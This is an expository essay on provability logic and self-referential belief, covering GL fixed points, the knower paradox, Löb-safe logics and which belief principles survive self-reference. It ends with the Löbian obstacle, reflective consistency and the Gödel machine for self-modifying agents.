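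So uniqueness alone does not produce a formula. □ also has a property that MOST lacks, which van Benthem calls persistence: if □A is true at a world, it is true at every later world. This property, which is positive introspection again, makes it possible to calculate H.

### Calculating a fixed point

An equation whose right side begins with a box, p ↔ □E(p), has the solution □E(⊤), found by replacing p with ⊤ inside the box.

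To see why, let H be □E(⊤) and suppose H is true at a world w. By persistence, H is true at every later world, so H and ⊤ agree there. Hence □E(H) agrees with □E(⊤) at w, and both are true. Now suppose H is false at w, and let v be a last world where H is false, either w itself or a world after it. H is true at every world after v, so □E(H) agrees with □E(⊤) at v, and both are false. If v is after w, then □E(H) is also false at w, since otherwise it would persist to v. So H and □E(H) agree at every world.

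If something stands outside the box, as in ¬□p, there is one more step:

1. Replace the whole box with ⊤ and simplify. Call the result D.
2. Put D for p in the original formula.

For ¬□p, step 1 gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and step 2 gives ¬□⊥. The recipe works because the boxed part, □p, satisfies its own equation. If r stands for □p, the original equation makes p equivalent to ¬r, so r is equivalent to □¬r. This begins with a box, and the solution for r is □¬⊤, or □⊥. Therefore p is ¬□⊥.

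| Equation | Meaning of p | Step 1 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | "I do not believe this sentence" | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | "I believe this sentence" | ⊤ | □⊤, equivalent to ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | "I believe that this sentence is false" | ⊤ | □¬⊤, equivalent to □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | "If I believe this sentence, then q" | q | □q → q |
| p ↔ □(p → q) | "I believe that this sentence implies q" | ⊤ | □(⊤ → q), equivalent to □q |

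The first two rows are Gödel's sentence and Henkin's. In the third row, p means "my beliefs are inconsistent". This is false for a consistent agent, but the agent cannot prove it false, because doing so would prove its own consistency. The last two rows differ in the position of the box, which changes the solution from self-trust about q to belief in q.

We can check the Curry sentence in a model with three worlds. Arrows lead from w₃ to w₂ and w₁, and from w₂ to w₁. Let q be "the copy is safe", which is true at w₁ and false at w₂ and w₃. The fifth column shows the value of p computed from the equation, and the last shows the value of the proposed solution, computed without using p.

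| World | Arrows to | q | □p | p, from □p → q | □q | □q → q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | none | true | true | true | true | true |
| w₂ | w₁ | false | true | false | true | false |
| w₃ | w₂, w₁ | false | false | true | false | true |

No arrows leave w₁, so □p and □q are both true there. Since q is also true at w₁, both conditionals are true. The only arrow from w₂ leads to w₁, where p and q are true, so □p and □q are true at w₂. But q is false at w₂, so both conditionals are false. One arrow from w₃ leads to w₂, where p and q are false, so □p and □q are false at w₃ and both conditionals are true. The Curry sentence is false only at w₂, where the program wrongly believes that the copy is safe.

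When p occurs in several boxes, we can remove them one at a time. This method comes from the proof that Reidhaar-Olson gave in *A new proof of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic* (1990), which van Benthem generalises. Take an equation that Alberucci and Facchini solve by another method:

p ↔ (□(p → q) → □¬p)

Replace the first box with ⊤. This leaves p ↔ □¬p, with solution □⊥. Replace the second box instead, and the right side becomes a conditional with a true conclusion, so the solution is ⊤. Now return to the original formula and put each solution for p in the box that was removed to find it:

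□(□⊥ → q) → □⊥

Alberucci and Facchini arrive at the same formula. Boxes nested inside other boxes need no special treatment, because the method removes only the outermost ones.

### What uniqueness means for an agent

In general, an axiom such as c ↔ (□c → q) for a new letter c is an extra assumption, but in GL it is only an abbreviation. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, gives the exact relation. If ⊡X stands for X ∧ □X, then for equations with no letter besides p, GL proves

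⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

A version of this result also holds for formulas with additional letters. An agent that accepts the self-referential axiom has exactly the same beliefs as one that accepts "c means □q → q".

The result also covers sentences of arithmetic constructed with the diagonal lemma. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves G ↔ A(G) for some sentence G, found by any method. By necessitation, it also proves that this equivalence is provable. The left side of the formula above therefore holds for G, and by the easy half of Solovay's theorem, so does the right side. So Peano arithmetic proves G ↔ H. For example, if two programmers use different tricks to each write a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, both sentences are provably equivalent to ¬□⊥, provided both use the standard provability predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that self-reference is not really necessary.

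As with the Curry sentence, the warehouse program gains nothing by refusing to consider self-referential sentences of this kind. Each can be replaced with an ordinary statement, but that statement may still be hard to prove or disprove. Gödel's sentence, for example, is equivalent to "my theory is consistent", but knowing this doesn't help the program prove either one.

The theorem extends to several sentences that refer to one another. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) proves a version for the intuitionistic counterpart of GL, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. The proof solves for one letter at a time. In GL, suppose p is equivalent to "r is not provable" and r is equivalent to "p is provable". Substituting □p for r gives p ↔ ¬□□p. Its solution is ¬□□⊥, so r is □¬□□⊥, which simplifies to □⊥, and neither solution contains p or r.

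In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report computer-checked proofs of these results in Lean 4, covering the fixed-point theorem with uniqueness, the match between GL and its Kripke models, and Solovay's theorem. They finished the proof of Solovay's theorem in April 2025 and, as far as they know, were the first to mechanise it. Bailitis had assumed the derivability conditions in his Coq proof, whereas Saitou and Noguchi construct a provability predicate and prove that it satisfies them. An earlier Lean proof by Gignoux covered fixed points only for formulas that begin with □ or its dual.

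Saitou and Noguchi obtain fixed points mainly through interpolation instead of the box-by-box method. If GL proves A → B, then there is a formula C, containing only letters that A and B share, such that GL proves A → C and C → B. Because fixed points are unique, if p satisfies the equation and is true, then any other letter r that satisfies the same equation is also true. The formula C for this implication can contain neither p nor r, and it is the fixed point. In principle Lean can compute this formula from a formal derivation, but someone has to enter the derivation by hand.

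### Least and greatest fixed points

Computer scientists describe the behaviour of programs with their own logic of fixed points, the modal μ-calculus. It adds two operators, μ and ν, to modal logic. The formula μx.A(x) is the least solution of x ↔ A(x), the one true at the fewest worlds, and νx.A(x) is the greatest. x must be positive in A, meaning that it occurs only under an even number of negations, so that both solutions exist. The μ-calculus can express properties that ordinary modal logic cannot, such as "there is an infinite path from here".

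The equation for Henkin's sentence is x ↔ □x. Its greatest solution is ⊤, which is true at every world. Its least solution is true exactly at the worlds from which no infinite path starts. The two solutions differ at a world with an arrow to itself, where x can consistently be either true or false. Henkin seemed to face this situation when both answers to his question looked coherent. The models of GL have no infinite paths, so the two solutions coincide and ⊤ is the only solution.

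Alberucci and Facchini show that least and greatest solutions coincide in this way for every formula in which x is positive and inside a modal operator. The μ-calculus then collapses over GL, meaning that every formula with μ or ν is equivalent to one without them. Van Benthem and Albert Visser had already proved the collapse, but they used the de Jongh-Sambin theorem. Van Benthem wrote in 2006 that this did not explain why the fixed points are definable, and that "the general reason seems unknown".

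Alberucci and Facchini's explanation is that the calculation stops after two steps. Applying A repeatedly to ⊤ approaches a greatest solution, and applying it repeatedly to ⊥ approaches a least one. In general this can go on forever. But if the arrows are transitive and x occurs once, inside a □, then A(A(⊤)) is already the greatest solution. If x instead occurs once inside a ◇ (where ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A), then A(A(⊥)) is the least. Over GL the greatest and least solutions are the same, so one can start from either ⊤ or ⊥, whichever finishes quickly.

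In Gödel's equation x ↔ ¬□x, x is negative, so Alberucci and Facchini first substitute the right side for x once. This gives x ↔ ¬□¬□x, or x ↔ ◇□x, in which x is positive. Because solutions are unique, the new equation has the same solution as the old one. Two iterations from ⊤ produce ◇□◇□⊤, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ in GL. They extend this method to every formula in which x stands inside a modal operator, which gives a new proof of the de Jongh-Sambin theorem.

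Their account agrees well with van Benthem's. In both, the absence of infinite paths makes the solution unique, and transitivity keeps the formula for it short.

### Where the theorem stops

If p occurs outside the boxes, an equation may have no solution or more than one. The equation p ↔ ¬p has none, since no formula has the same truth value as its negation, while every formula solves p ↔ p. Having every p inside a box is sufficient for a solution but not necessary. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) reports Visser's result that a fixed point still exists if every occurrence of p outside the boxes is positive. This fixed point need not be unique. For example, both q and ⊥ solve p ↔ (p ∧ q).

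The condition does little to restrict a formal agent, because the diagonal lemma only produces sentences that mention their own names inside some predicate. To get p ↔ ¬p from it, the agent would need a truth predicate for its whole language, and Tarski's argument rules that out.

Quantifiers are a more serious limit. The warehouse program needs them to express "whatever the copy proves is true". Franco Montagna showed that QGL, the most direct extension of GL to predicate logic, lacks the fixed-point property. The diagonal lemma still supplies self-referential sentences with quantifiers, but the fixed-point theorem no longer guarantees that each has an equivalent without self-reference. *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) recovers the property for a different logic, with an axiom □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ that limits every path to at most n steps. It would be strange for an agent to believe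 this axiom, since it means that a contradiction is provable, or provably provable, and so on up to some fixed depth.

Some propositional logics weaker than GL do have fixed points. Lorenzo Sacchetti found a family of them, but the proof gave no way to compute the fixed points. Kurahashi and Okawa supplied a method in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (2018). None of these logics can include positive introspection without becoming at least as strong as GL. As Litak and Visser note in *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019), Löb's argument uses only one fixed point, the Curry sentence, to derive his principle. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) proves in algebraic form, without assuming that every sentence is true or false, that given positive introspection, all the fixed points exist exactly when the Löb axiom holds. Adding them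 to K and 4 therefore gives GL.

The one-world model, in which the world's only arrow leads back to itself, is a quick test for other principles of belief. In this model □p has the same truth value as p, so p ↔ ¬□p becomes p ↔ ¬p. Any logic that is sound for this model therefore has no formula equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". KD45, the usual logic of belief, and S5, the usual logic of knowledge, are both sound for it, so such a sentence can only be added to them as an extra assumption.

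## Which principles of belief self-reference makes inconsistent

KD45 and S5 become inconsistent when they include a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". The diagonal lemma shows that any agent that can do arithmetic can form such a sentence, so its designer has to give up some of the usual principles of belief. Short derivations show which ones.

### Smullyan's reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan restated theorems about provability as facts about believers in the paper *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) and the puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987). Many of the puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Let k be "this native is a knight". If the native says p, k is true exactly when p is, so a visitor who accepts the rules of the island believes k ↔ p.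 A native who says "you will never believe that I am a knight" therefore gives her the equivalence k ↔ ¬□k without any coding of sentences.

Smullyan sorts reasoners by how much they know about their own reasoning. Type 1 reasoners believe every tautology, and they believe q whenever they believe both p and p → q. Type 2 reasoners also believe every instance of distribution (K), so they know their beliefs are closed under modus ponens. Type 3 reasoners are also "normal", meaning that whenever they believe p, they believe □p. Type 4 reasoners also know they are normal, so they believe □p → □□p for every p. Smullyan stops there because type 4 reasoners already know they are type 4. Peano arithmetic is type 4 because it satisfies the derivability conditions.

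The effect of the native's remark depends on what the visitor believes about herself. Suppose she is of type 1 and "conceited", Smullyan's word for someone who believes □p → p for every p. She reasons that if she ever believes the native is a knight, then he is one. But if he is a knight, his remark is true, and she will never believe that he is one. So she will never believe it. That is what he said, so he is a knight. She now believes k and also believes that she does not believe k.

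Her beliefs are not yet inconsistent, because she may be wrong about what she believes. If she is normal, however, she also believes □k, which contradicts her belief in ¬□k. A visitor of type 4 needs much less conceit to become inconsistent. She only has to believe that she is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to believers. The visitor could avoid the inconsistency by doubting the rules of the island, but Smullyan points out that a mathematical system cannot avoid it this way, because it proves the equivalence itself.

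A reasoner is "reflexive" if for every q there is some p, called a Curry sentence for q, such that the reasoner believes p ↔ (□p → q). A reasoner is "modest" if they believe □p → p only when they believe p. Löb's theorem, applied to belief, is that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. Such a reasoner can believe "if I believe that the shop is open, then it is" only if they already believe that the shop is open.

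Smullyan illustrates the theorem with a self-fulfilling belief. A reasoner of type 4 who suffers from rheumatism wants to try the island's sulphur baths. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, tells him that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. He takes the cure and then starts to worry, because he has no evidence that he will ever believe in it. A native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

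The remark makes "this native is a knight" a Curry sentence for "the cure will work", and the doctor has already given the patient self-trust about the cure. The patient therefore concludes that the native is a knight, and then that the cure will work, by the same argument the warehouse program used to approve its copy.

The patient reaches the same belief by the same steps whether or not the doctor was right, but his rheumatism goes away only if the doctor was right. The baths have at least a possible mechanism, since a patient's confidence can affect his health. The warehouse program has nothing comparable, because believing that its copy is safe does not change the copy's code.

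Normal reasoners believe □p whenever they believe p. *Forever Undecided* calls reasoners "stable" if, conversely, they believe p whenever they believe □p. A consistent, stable and reflexive reasoner of type 4 can never decide whether they are consistent. If they believed ¬□⊥, that they are consistent, they would believe the equivalent □⊥ → ⊥, and because they are modest, they would then believe ⊥. If they believed □⊥, that they are inconsistent, they would also believe ⊥, because they are stable. A consistent reasoner who is not stable can wrongly believe that they are inconsistent.

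### The knower paradox

The conceited visitor believes that her beliefs are true. For knowledge, logicians usually go further and adopt the truth axiom itself, □p → p, together with necessitation. The sentence k refutes this pair of principles in five lines:

1. □k → k, by the truth axiom.
2. k → ¬□k, because k is equivalent to ¬□k.
3. ¬□k, because by lines 1 and 2 □k would imply its own negation.
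4. k, because k is equivalent to line 3.
5. □k, by necessitation from line 4.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument, known as the knower paradox, in 1960, and Montague developed it into a general theorem in 1963. The derivation uses neither distribution nor either kind of introspection. Self-reference therefore makes S5 inconsistent, along with every weaker logic of knowledge that keeps the truth axiom and necessitation.

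A designer might object to line 5 because line 4 depends on the truth axiom, which is one of the designer's principles about knowledge, and perhaps the agent should only have to know the theorems of logic and arithmetic. Bolander proves a version of Montague's theorem that covers this case. It replaces full necessitation with three assumptions: the agent knows every theorem of Robinson arithmetic, it knows every instance of the truth axiom, and its knowledge satisfies distribution. The agent can then derive lines 1 to 4 itself. It knows □k → k and k → ¬□k, so it knows ¬□k, and therefore it knows k. This contradicts line 3, that the agent does not know k, which the designer can still derive.

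The designer can avoid the inconsistency by making the agent's knowledge true without letting the agent know that it is true. For example, □ can stand for provability in Peano arithmetic, with the truth axiom added from outside. The same restriction kept the warehouse program's principle about safe copies harmless, and it has the same drawback here, because the principle does not cover everything the agent can now prove.

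Smullyan gives a version of the paradox that replaces "know" with "correctly believe". A native says to a visitor, "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight." If the rules of the island hold and the visitor accepts them, a contradiction follows even for a reasoner of type 1. Smullyan concludes that no native could make this remark to such a visitor. An agent with a knowledge predicate can't dismiss the sentence this way, because the diagonal lemma constructs it.

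Given the truth axiom, Bolander's block-stacking robot also ends in a contradiction if its designer adds the axiom that the robot knows the sentence "I know no sentence about the striped block".

### Beliefs that may be false

Since beliefs can be false, logics of belief replace the truth axiom with the weaker principle D. KD45 combines D with distribution and positive and negative introspection.

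Löb's theorem shows that KD45 is inconsistent when there is a Curry sentence for ⊥. D implies that the agent does not believe ⊥, and ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem then yields ⊥, using necessitation, distribution, positive introspection and the Curry sentence. This argument does not use negative introspection, so dropping that principle alone would not restore consistency.

Suppose the designer drops D instead and accepts that the agent may sometimes contradict itself. The remaining logic, K45, is consistent, but its agent believes everything. The argument considers whether the agent believes k:

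1. Suppose it does not. By negative introspection, it believes ¬□k. It also believes that k is equivalent to ¬□k, so it believes k after all.
2. So it believes k. By positive introspection, it believes □k.
3. Since it believes k, it also believes the equivalent sentence ¬□k.
4. It believes both □k and ¬□k, and therefore every sentence.

Bolander uses nearly the same argument, with D as an additional premise, to show that an agent with "perfect introspection" has an inconsistent theory. The agent only has to believe the theorems of Robinson arithmetic. If it has full necessitation, it does not need positive introspection, because step 1 makes □k a theorem and necessitation then gives □□k.

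Negative introspection is damaging because it gives the agent self-trust about every sentence. For any sentence p, if the agent believes p, it also believes the weaker claim □p → p. If it does not believe p, negative introspection makes it believe ¬□p, which also implies □p → p. By Löb's theorem, an agent with positive introspection and self-trust about every sentence believes every sentence. Without negative introspection, K and 4 lead only to GL, whose agents are modest.

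Richmond Thomason's theorem of 1980 makes self-trust a premise. In Bolander's version, the following five principles are jointly inconsistent:

- The agent believes □p → p, for every p.
- It believes every theorem of Robinson arithmetic.
- Its beliefs satisfy distribution.
- Its beliefs satisfy D.
- Its beliefs satisfy positive introspection.

The agent believes □k → k by the first principle and k → ¬□k by the second, so it believes ¬□k and therefore k. By positive introspection it also believes □k, so it believes both □k and ¬□k, which violates D. Without D, the same steps imply that the agent believes everything.

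Thomason's premises allow the agent to have false beliefs, so replacing the truth axiom with D is not enough to avoid inconsistency. The agent must also be able to doubt that all its beliefs are true. This is fairly natural for a person, who can be confident in each of her beliefs and still expect some of them to be mistaken, but it is more awkward for an agent that has to approve a successor with the same beliefs.

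These theorems are the main reason many researchers prefer a belief operator to a predicate. But the derivations depend only on the equivalence k ↔ ¬□k, and *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (Perlis, 1986) argues that the usual modal logics are no more secure than predicate theories once they have self-reference.

### Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) accepts that a logic for human-like agents must include self-referential sentences, and looks for principles of knowledge and belief that are compatible with them. It lists four conditions that together produce Löb's theorem: Curry sentences (which it calls Löb sentences), distribution, positive introspection and necessitation.

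One of his arguments for including these sentences is that people can understand "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". He also points out that game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. This second argument is weaker, because the defined sentence occurs only positively in the equation for common knowledge, and such equations have a solution in every Kripke model. But when q is false, the equation for a Curry sentence has no solution in the model with a single world and an arrow from that world to itself.

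In Ahrenbach's terminology, a logic "crashes" if it derives Löb's theorem for an operator that also satisfies D or the truth axiom. He shows that four well-known logics crash:

- S5;
- S4, Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, which has positive but not negative introspection;
- KD45;
- a logic by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief.

In Kraus and Lehmann's logic, an agent that believes something knows that it believes it. Since knowledge implies belief, the agent also believes that it believes it. This principle is called positive introspection.

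Ahrenbach considers keeping Löb's theorem and giving up the truth axiom for knowledge, but he thinks this would need a philosophical defence he is not prepared to give. He believes that giving up axiom D for belief would turn a standard of correct reasoning into a mere description of people with contradictory beliefs. He therefore drops positive introspection. He also drops negative introspection for belief, because in his system it would bring positive introspection back.

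His two replacement logics have separate operators for knowledge and belief, which we can write as Know and Bel. In both logics, knowledge satisfies distribution, the truth axiom and necessitation, belief satisfies distribution and D, and knowledge implies belief. They differ in one further axiom, which limits what the agent may believe:

| Logic | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LSEDᴿ | Reasonable belief: Bel p → ¬Bel ¬Know p | If the agent believes p, it does not believe that it fails to know p. |
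| LSEDˢ | Supported belief: Bel p → ¬Know ¬Know p | If the agent believes p, it does not know that it fails to know p. |

Suppose Zoe believes there is a hen in the yard. Under the principle of reasonable belief, she can't also believe that this is a guess rather than knowledge. Supported belief is weaker and only rules out her knowing that it is a guess. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, Bel p → Bel Know p, under which Zoe would regard all her beliefs as knowledge. He considers that axiom overconfident, and it would also restore positive introspection for belief.

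Ahrenbach proves that neither logic derives Löb's theorem. But both keep the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge, which are the only principles of knowledge that the knower paradox requires. Let k be equivalent to ¬Know k. By the truth axiom, Know k implies k, which implies ¬Know k, so ¬Know k holds. Then k holds, and by necessitation so does Know k. Both logics are therefore inconsistent once they contain the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach wants them to have. He comes close to this point in his introduction, where he says that self-reference seems to make the truth axiom inconsistent, but he tests a logic's safety only by whether it derives Löb's theorem.

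The designer cannot keep the new axioms by allowing self-reference for belief but not for knowledge, as another derivation shows. Let b be equivalent to ¬Bel b, "I do not believe this sentence".

1. ¬Know b. If the agent knew b, then b would be true and the agent would not believe it, but knowledge implies belief.
2. Know ¬Know b, by necessitation, and therefore also Bel ¬Know b.
3. ¬Bel b, by reasonable belief or by supported belief.
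4. b, because b is equivalent to line 3.
5. Know b, by necessitation, which contradicts line 1.

Ahrenbach supports his claim that the logics are safe with Kripke models in which Löb's theorem fails. In one model, an arrow leads from a world w to a world v, and v's only arrow leads back to v. At v, b ↔ ¬Bel b becomes the contradiction b ↔ ¬b, so the model cannot contain such a sentence b. Models like this show only the undisputed point that the logics are consistent without self-reference.

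### What survives

Without the knowledge operator and the new axiom, Ahrenbach's logic of belief consists of distribution, D and necessitation. These three principles are consistent with self-reference. In 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard sorted principles about truth predicates into consistent and inconsistent combinations, and one consistent combination contains all three, with "true" in place of "believed".

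A chain of worlds shows why they are consistent. Call the worlds w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, with one arrow from each world to the one numbered just below it and none from w₀. At w₀ the agent believes every sentence. At every other world it believes exactly the sentences that are true at the world its arrow leads to. Starting from w₀, this settles the truth value of every sentence at every world, including sentences that refer to themselves:

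| World | Arrow to | □k | k, equivalent to ¬□k |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | none | true | false |
| w₁ | w₀ | false | true |
| w₂ | w₁ | true | false |
| w₃ | w₂ | false | true |

The truth values continue to alternate. Distribution is true everywhere, and D is true everywhere except at w₀. If a sentence φ is true from some world upwards, then "the agent believes φ" is true from the next world upwards. Each use of necessitation can therefore produce a sentence that is false at one more world at the bottom of the chain. A proof uses necessitation only finitely many times, so every theorem is true from some world upwards. Since 0 = 1 is false at every world, it is not a theorem.

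The truth axiom fails at w₂, where the agent believes k but k is false. Positive introspection also fails in general, because the arrows are not transitive.

This combination lets an agent believe that its own beliefs are consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a reflexive reasoner of type 4. The agent's theory proves this consistency by D, and the agent believes it by necessitation. But the warehouse program can't use this combination as long as "I believe" means "my theory proves", because positive introspection then follows from arithmetic and the designer can't leave it out. The designer would have to give □ another meaning and explain why the program should act on beliefs of that kind.

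Vann McGee showed in 1985 that adding a principle about quantifiers to distribution, D and necessitation makes the theory ω-inconsistent. Under this principle, if for every number n the agent believes that n has some property, then it believes that every number has the property. For example, if the warehouse program believes of each order number that the order has shipped, it should believe that all the orders have shipped.

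The notation □ⁿg means g preceded by n boxes. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence g equivalent to "for some n ≥ 1, □ⁿg is false".

1. Suppose g is false. Then □g, □□g, □□□g and so on are all true.
2. From □□g onwards, these sentences mean that the agent believes □ⁿg for every n of at least 1. By the quantifier principle, it believes that □ⁿg is true for every such n. This is equivalent to ¬g, so it believes ¬g.
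3. It also believes g, by line 1, which contradicts D. So g is true.
4. By repeated necessitation, □g, □□g, □□□g and so on are all theorems.

The theory therefore proves that □ⁿg is false for some n, but also proves □ⁿg for each particular n. Smullyan compares this to a cheque "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks, each of which refuses it.

In the chain of worlds, the quantifier principle is true everywhere, and g is true at every world except w₀. At w₁, g is true because □g is false, at w₂ because □□g is false, and so on. At each world, putting some number of boxes in front of g gives a false sentence, but no single number does so at every world.

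The harm is limited to the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Arithmetic is the same at every world of the chain, and every theorem is true at some world, so any theorem that does not mention belief is true. The designer can avoid ω-inconsistency by giving up the quantifier principle. Suppose the agent believes exactly the sentences that are true at some world of the chain and at every world above it. These beliefs satisfy distribution and D, and they include every theorem, so the theory is true of the ordinary natural numbers. The agent believes □ⁿg for each n but does not believe that □ⁿg is true for every n. It believes neither k nor its negation, because k keeps alternating between true and false all the way up the chain.

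### Which possible-worlds models allow self-reference

In 2003 Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch asked which arrangements of worlds and arrows (called frames) allow this kind of construction. A frame allows it if the belief predicate can be interpreted so that, at each world, the agent believes exactly the sentences that are true at every world reached by an arrow from that world. The numbers are the ordinary natural numbers at every world.

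If no infinite path of arrows starts anywhere in the frame, there is exactly one such interpretation. The construction starts at the end worlds and works back along the arrows, as in the models of GL, but it also covers sentences with quantifiers.

No such interpretation exists if every world has an outgoing arrow. In one, D, distribution and McGee's quantifier principle would be true at every world, and everything true at every world would also be believed at every world. By McGee's argument, g would then be true at every world, and so would □g, □□g and so on. But g can be true only if one of these is false for some ordinary number n. The result excludes all frames for the truth axiom, in which every world has an arrow to itself, and all frames for KD45.

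The same argument applies to the part of a frame reachable from a given world, so every world must have a finite path to an end world. Frames that meet this condition but also contain infinite paths need a finer analysis.

At w₁, the agent in the chain is consistent but believes that it is inconsistent. At w₂, it believes that it is consistent but also believes that it believes it is inconsistent. In any suitable frame, this kind of doubt must appear after some finite number of steps.

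### Restricting the principles to some sentences

The designer could also keep the strong principles but assert them only for sentences that don't lead to contradiction. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that this works for "regular" sentences, in which the belief predicate applies only to the names of particular regular sentences and never to a variable. Bolander reports that the principles in his version of Montague's theorem are consistent when restricted to these sentences, and so are the principles in his version of Thomason's.

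"I know that the dotted block is on the black one" and "I know that I do not know where the striped block is" are both regular. "Whatever the copy proves is true" is not regular, because it applies the predicate "the copy proves" to a variable. Bolander points out that an operator language could already express every regular sentence, so the restriction gives up the main advantage of having a belief predicate.

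He therefore looks for a larger safe class. He draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to, and counts a sentence as self-referential if it lies on a loop. He excludes these sentences and obtains consistent theories that cover many more sentences than the regular ones, including some that quantify over what an agent knows. The agent has no general principles for the excluded sentences.

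The table summarises the combinations for an agent that has sentences such as k in its language.

| Principles | Verdict | Reason or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truth axiom and necessitation (S4, S5, Ahrenbach's logics) | Inconsistent | The knower paradox needs no introspection. |
| Truth axiom, knowledge of the truth axiom and of arithmetic, distribution | Inconsistent | The agent can go through the knower paradox itself. |
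| Distribution, D, positive introspection and necessitation (included in KD45) | Inconsistent | Löb's theorem turns D into a proof of ⊥. |
| Distribution, both kinds of introspection and necessitation (K45) | Consistent | The agent believes every sentence. |
| Thomason's five principles | Inconsistent | Without D, the agent believes every sentence. |
| Distribution, positive introspection and necessitation (leading to GL) | Consistent | The agent has self-trust only about what it already believes. |
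| Distribution, D and necessitation | Consistent | Without positive introspection, □ cannot mean provability in the agent's own theory. |
| The same three with McGee's quantifier principle | Consistent but ω-inconsistent | The theory cannot be true of the ordinary numbers. |
| Montague's or Thomason's principles for regular sentences only | Consistent | The principles do not cover "whatever the copy proves is true". |

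## Reflective consistency and the Löbian obstacle

A consistent agent that believes what it can prove has self-trust only about sentences it already believes. A robot that only stacks blocks can still do its job despite this limit, but a self-modifying agent has more trouble because it has to judge its own way of reasoning before it decides whether to keep it, change it or pass it on to a successor.

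### Agents that would keep their own rules

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its own way of reasoning and deciding after examining it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, often uses the term in his writing on decision theory, where the standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99 times out of 100 examines an agent and then prepares two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

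Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The contents of the boxes are settled by the time the agent chooses, and taking both gives it $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so it takes both. Agents that take both average about $11,000, while agents that take only the opaque box average about $990,000.

Now suppose the same agent can rewrite its code the day before the predictor examines it. If it becomes an agent that takes one box, the predictor will fill the opaque box, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite, even though the agent will then no longer follow causal decision theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that this happens in a large class of problems. His alternative treats a choice as the output of a computation that the predictor's model shares, and it recommends taking one box. In his post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision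 Theory*, he asks for answers to such problems that are reflectively consistent, as well as intuitive and profitable.

A bad rule can also be reflectively consistent. The causal agent has a reason to make itself take one box only from predictors that examine it after the rewrite. If a predictor examined it last week, nothing the agent does today can change the contents of the box, so the rewritten agent still takes both boxes. This rewritten agent, nicknamed "son of CDT", seems to have no reason to change further. Updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before any information came in, takes one box in both cases, and an agent using it would also keep it. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* concludes from these two examples that we can't rely on an AI with a bad decision theory to correct that theory.

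### Logical consistency, goals and tiling

The causal agent may have consistent beliefs, so logical consistency does not make an agent reflectively consistent. An agent can also be reflectively consistent while its beliefs are inconsistent. If a designer lets the warehouse program trust all its own proofs, the program can prove every sentence, including "my present rule is the best one", and may then keep its rule because of that proof.

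Reflective consistency also differs from keeping a goal. The causal agent wants money before and after its rewrite, so it keeps its goal while changing its decision rule. An agent can also be reflectively consistent and fail to preserve its goal. Suppose a program accepts any plan it expects to ship at least 95% of orders on time. It has no reason to replace this standard and would approve a successor that shares it. But it would also approve a successor whose only goal is to save fuel, if it expected that successor to meet the standard. LessWrong's *Reflective Decision Theory* describes reflective consistency as necessary for an AI to preserve a friendly value system through its self-modifications, but the fuel-saving successor shows that it is not sufficient.

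Some researchers use "tiling" and "reflective consistency" for the same problem, as the project description *seeking collaborators* does. It defines a set of properties as tiling if no self-modification will change them when predecessor and successor both have them. The two notions differ for an agent that can't approve any successor. Such an agent keeps its way of reasoning only because every alternative fails its test. An exact copy of itself fails too, so no chain of successors ever starts. The simplest proof-based agents are like this.

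### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program called the Gödel machine. It contains a searcher that looks for proofs about the program's own code. When the searcher proves that a rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine carries it out. Any part of the code can change in this way, including the searcher. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat the Gödel machine as the canonical example of a design that accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement.

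If the proof system is sound, the machine never accepts a bad update, but it misses some good ones. Suppose an update counts as an improvement when the new program outputs 1 on a given input and the old program does not. No procedure can list all the improvements, because the old program might run forever, and no amount of waiting confirms that it will never output 1. But a procedure can list every update the machine could accept, by going through all possible proofs in order, so this list must omit some improvements. It must omit infinitely many, because if it omitted only finitely many, adding them by hand would give a complete list.

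Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a later system that is named after the Gödel machine but doesn't use proofs. It keeps a growing archive of agents, which it modifies and then scores on tasks. Relying on scores brings back the warehouse program's original difficulty, because the scores cover only the situations that came up in the tests.

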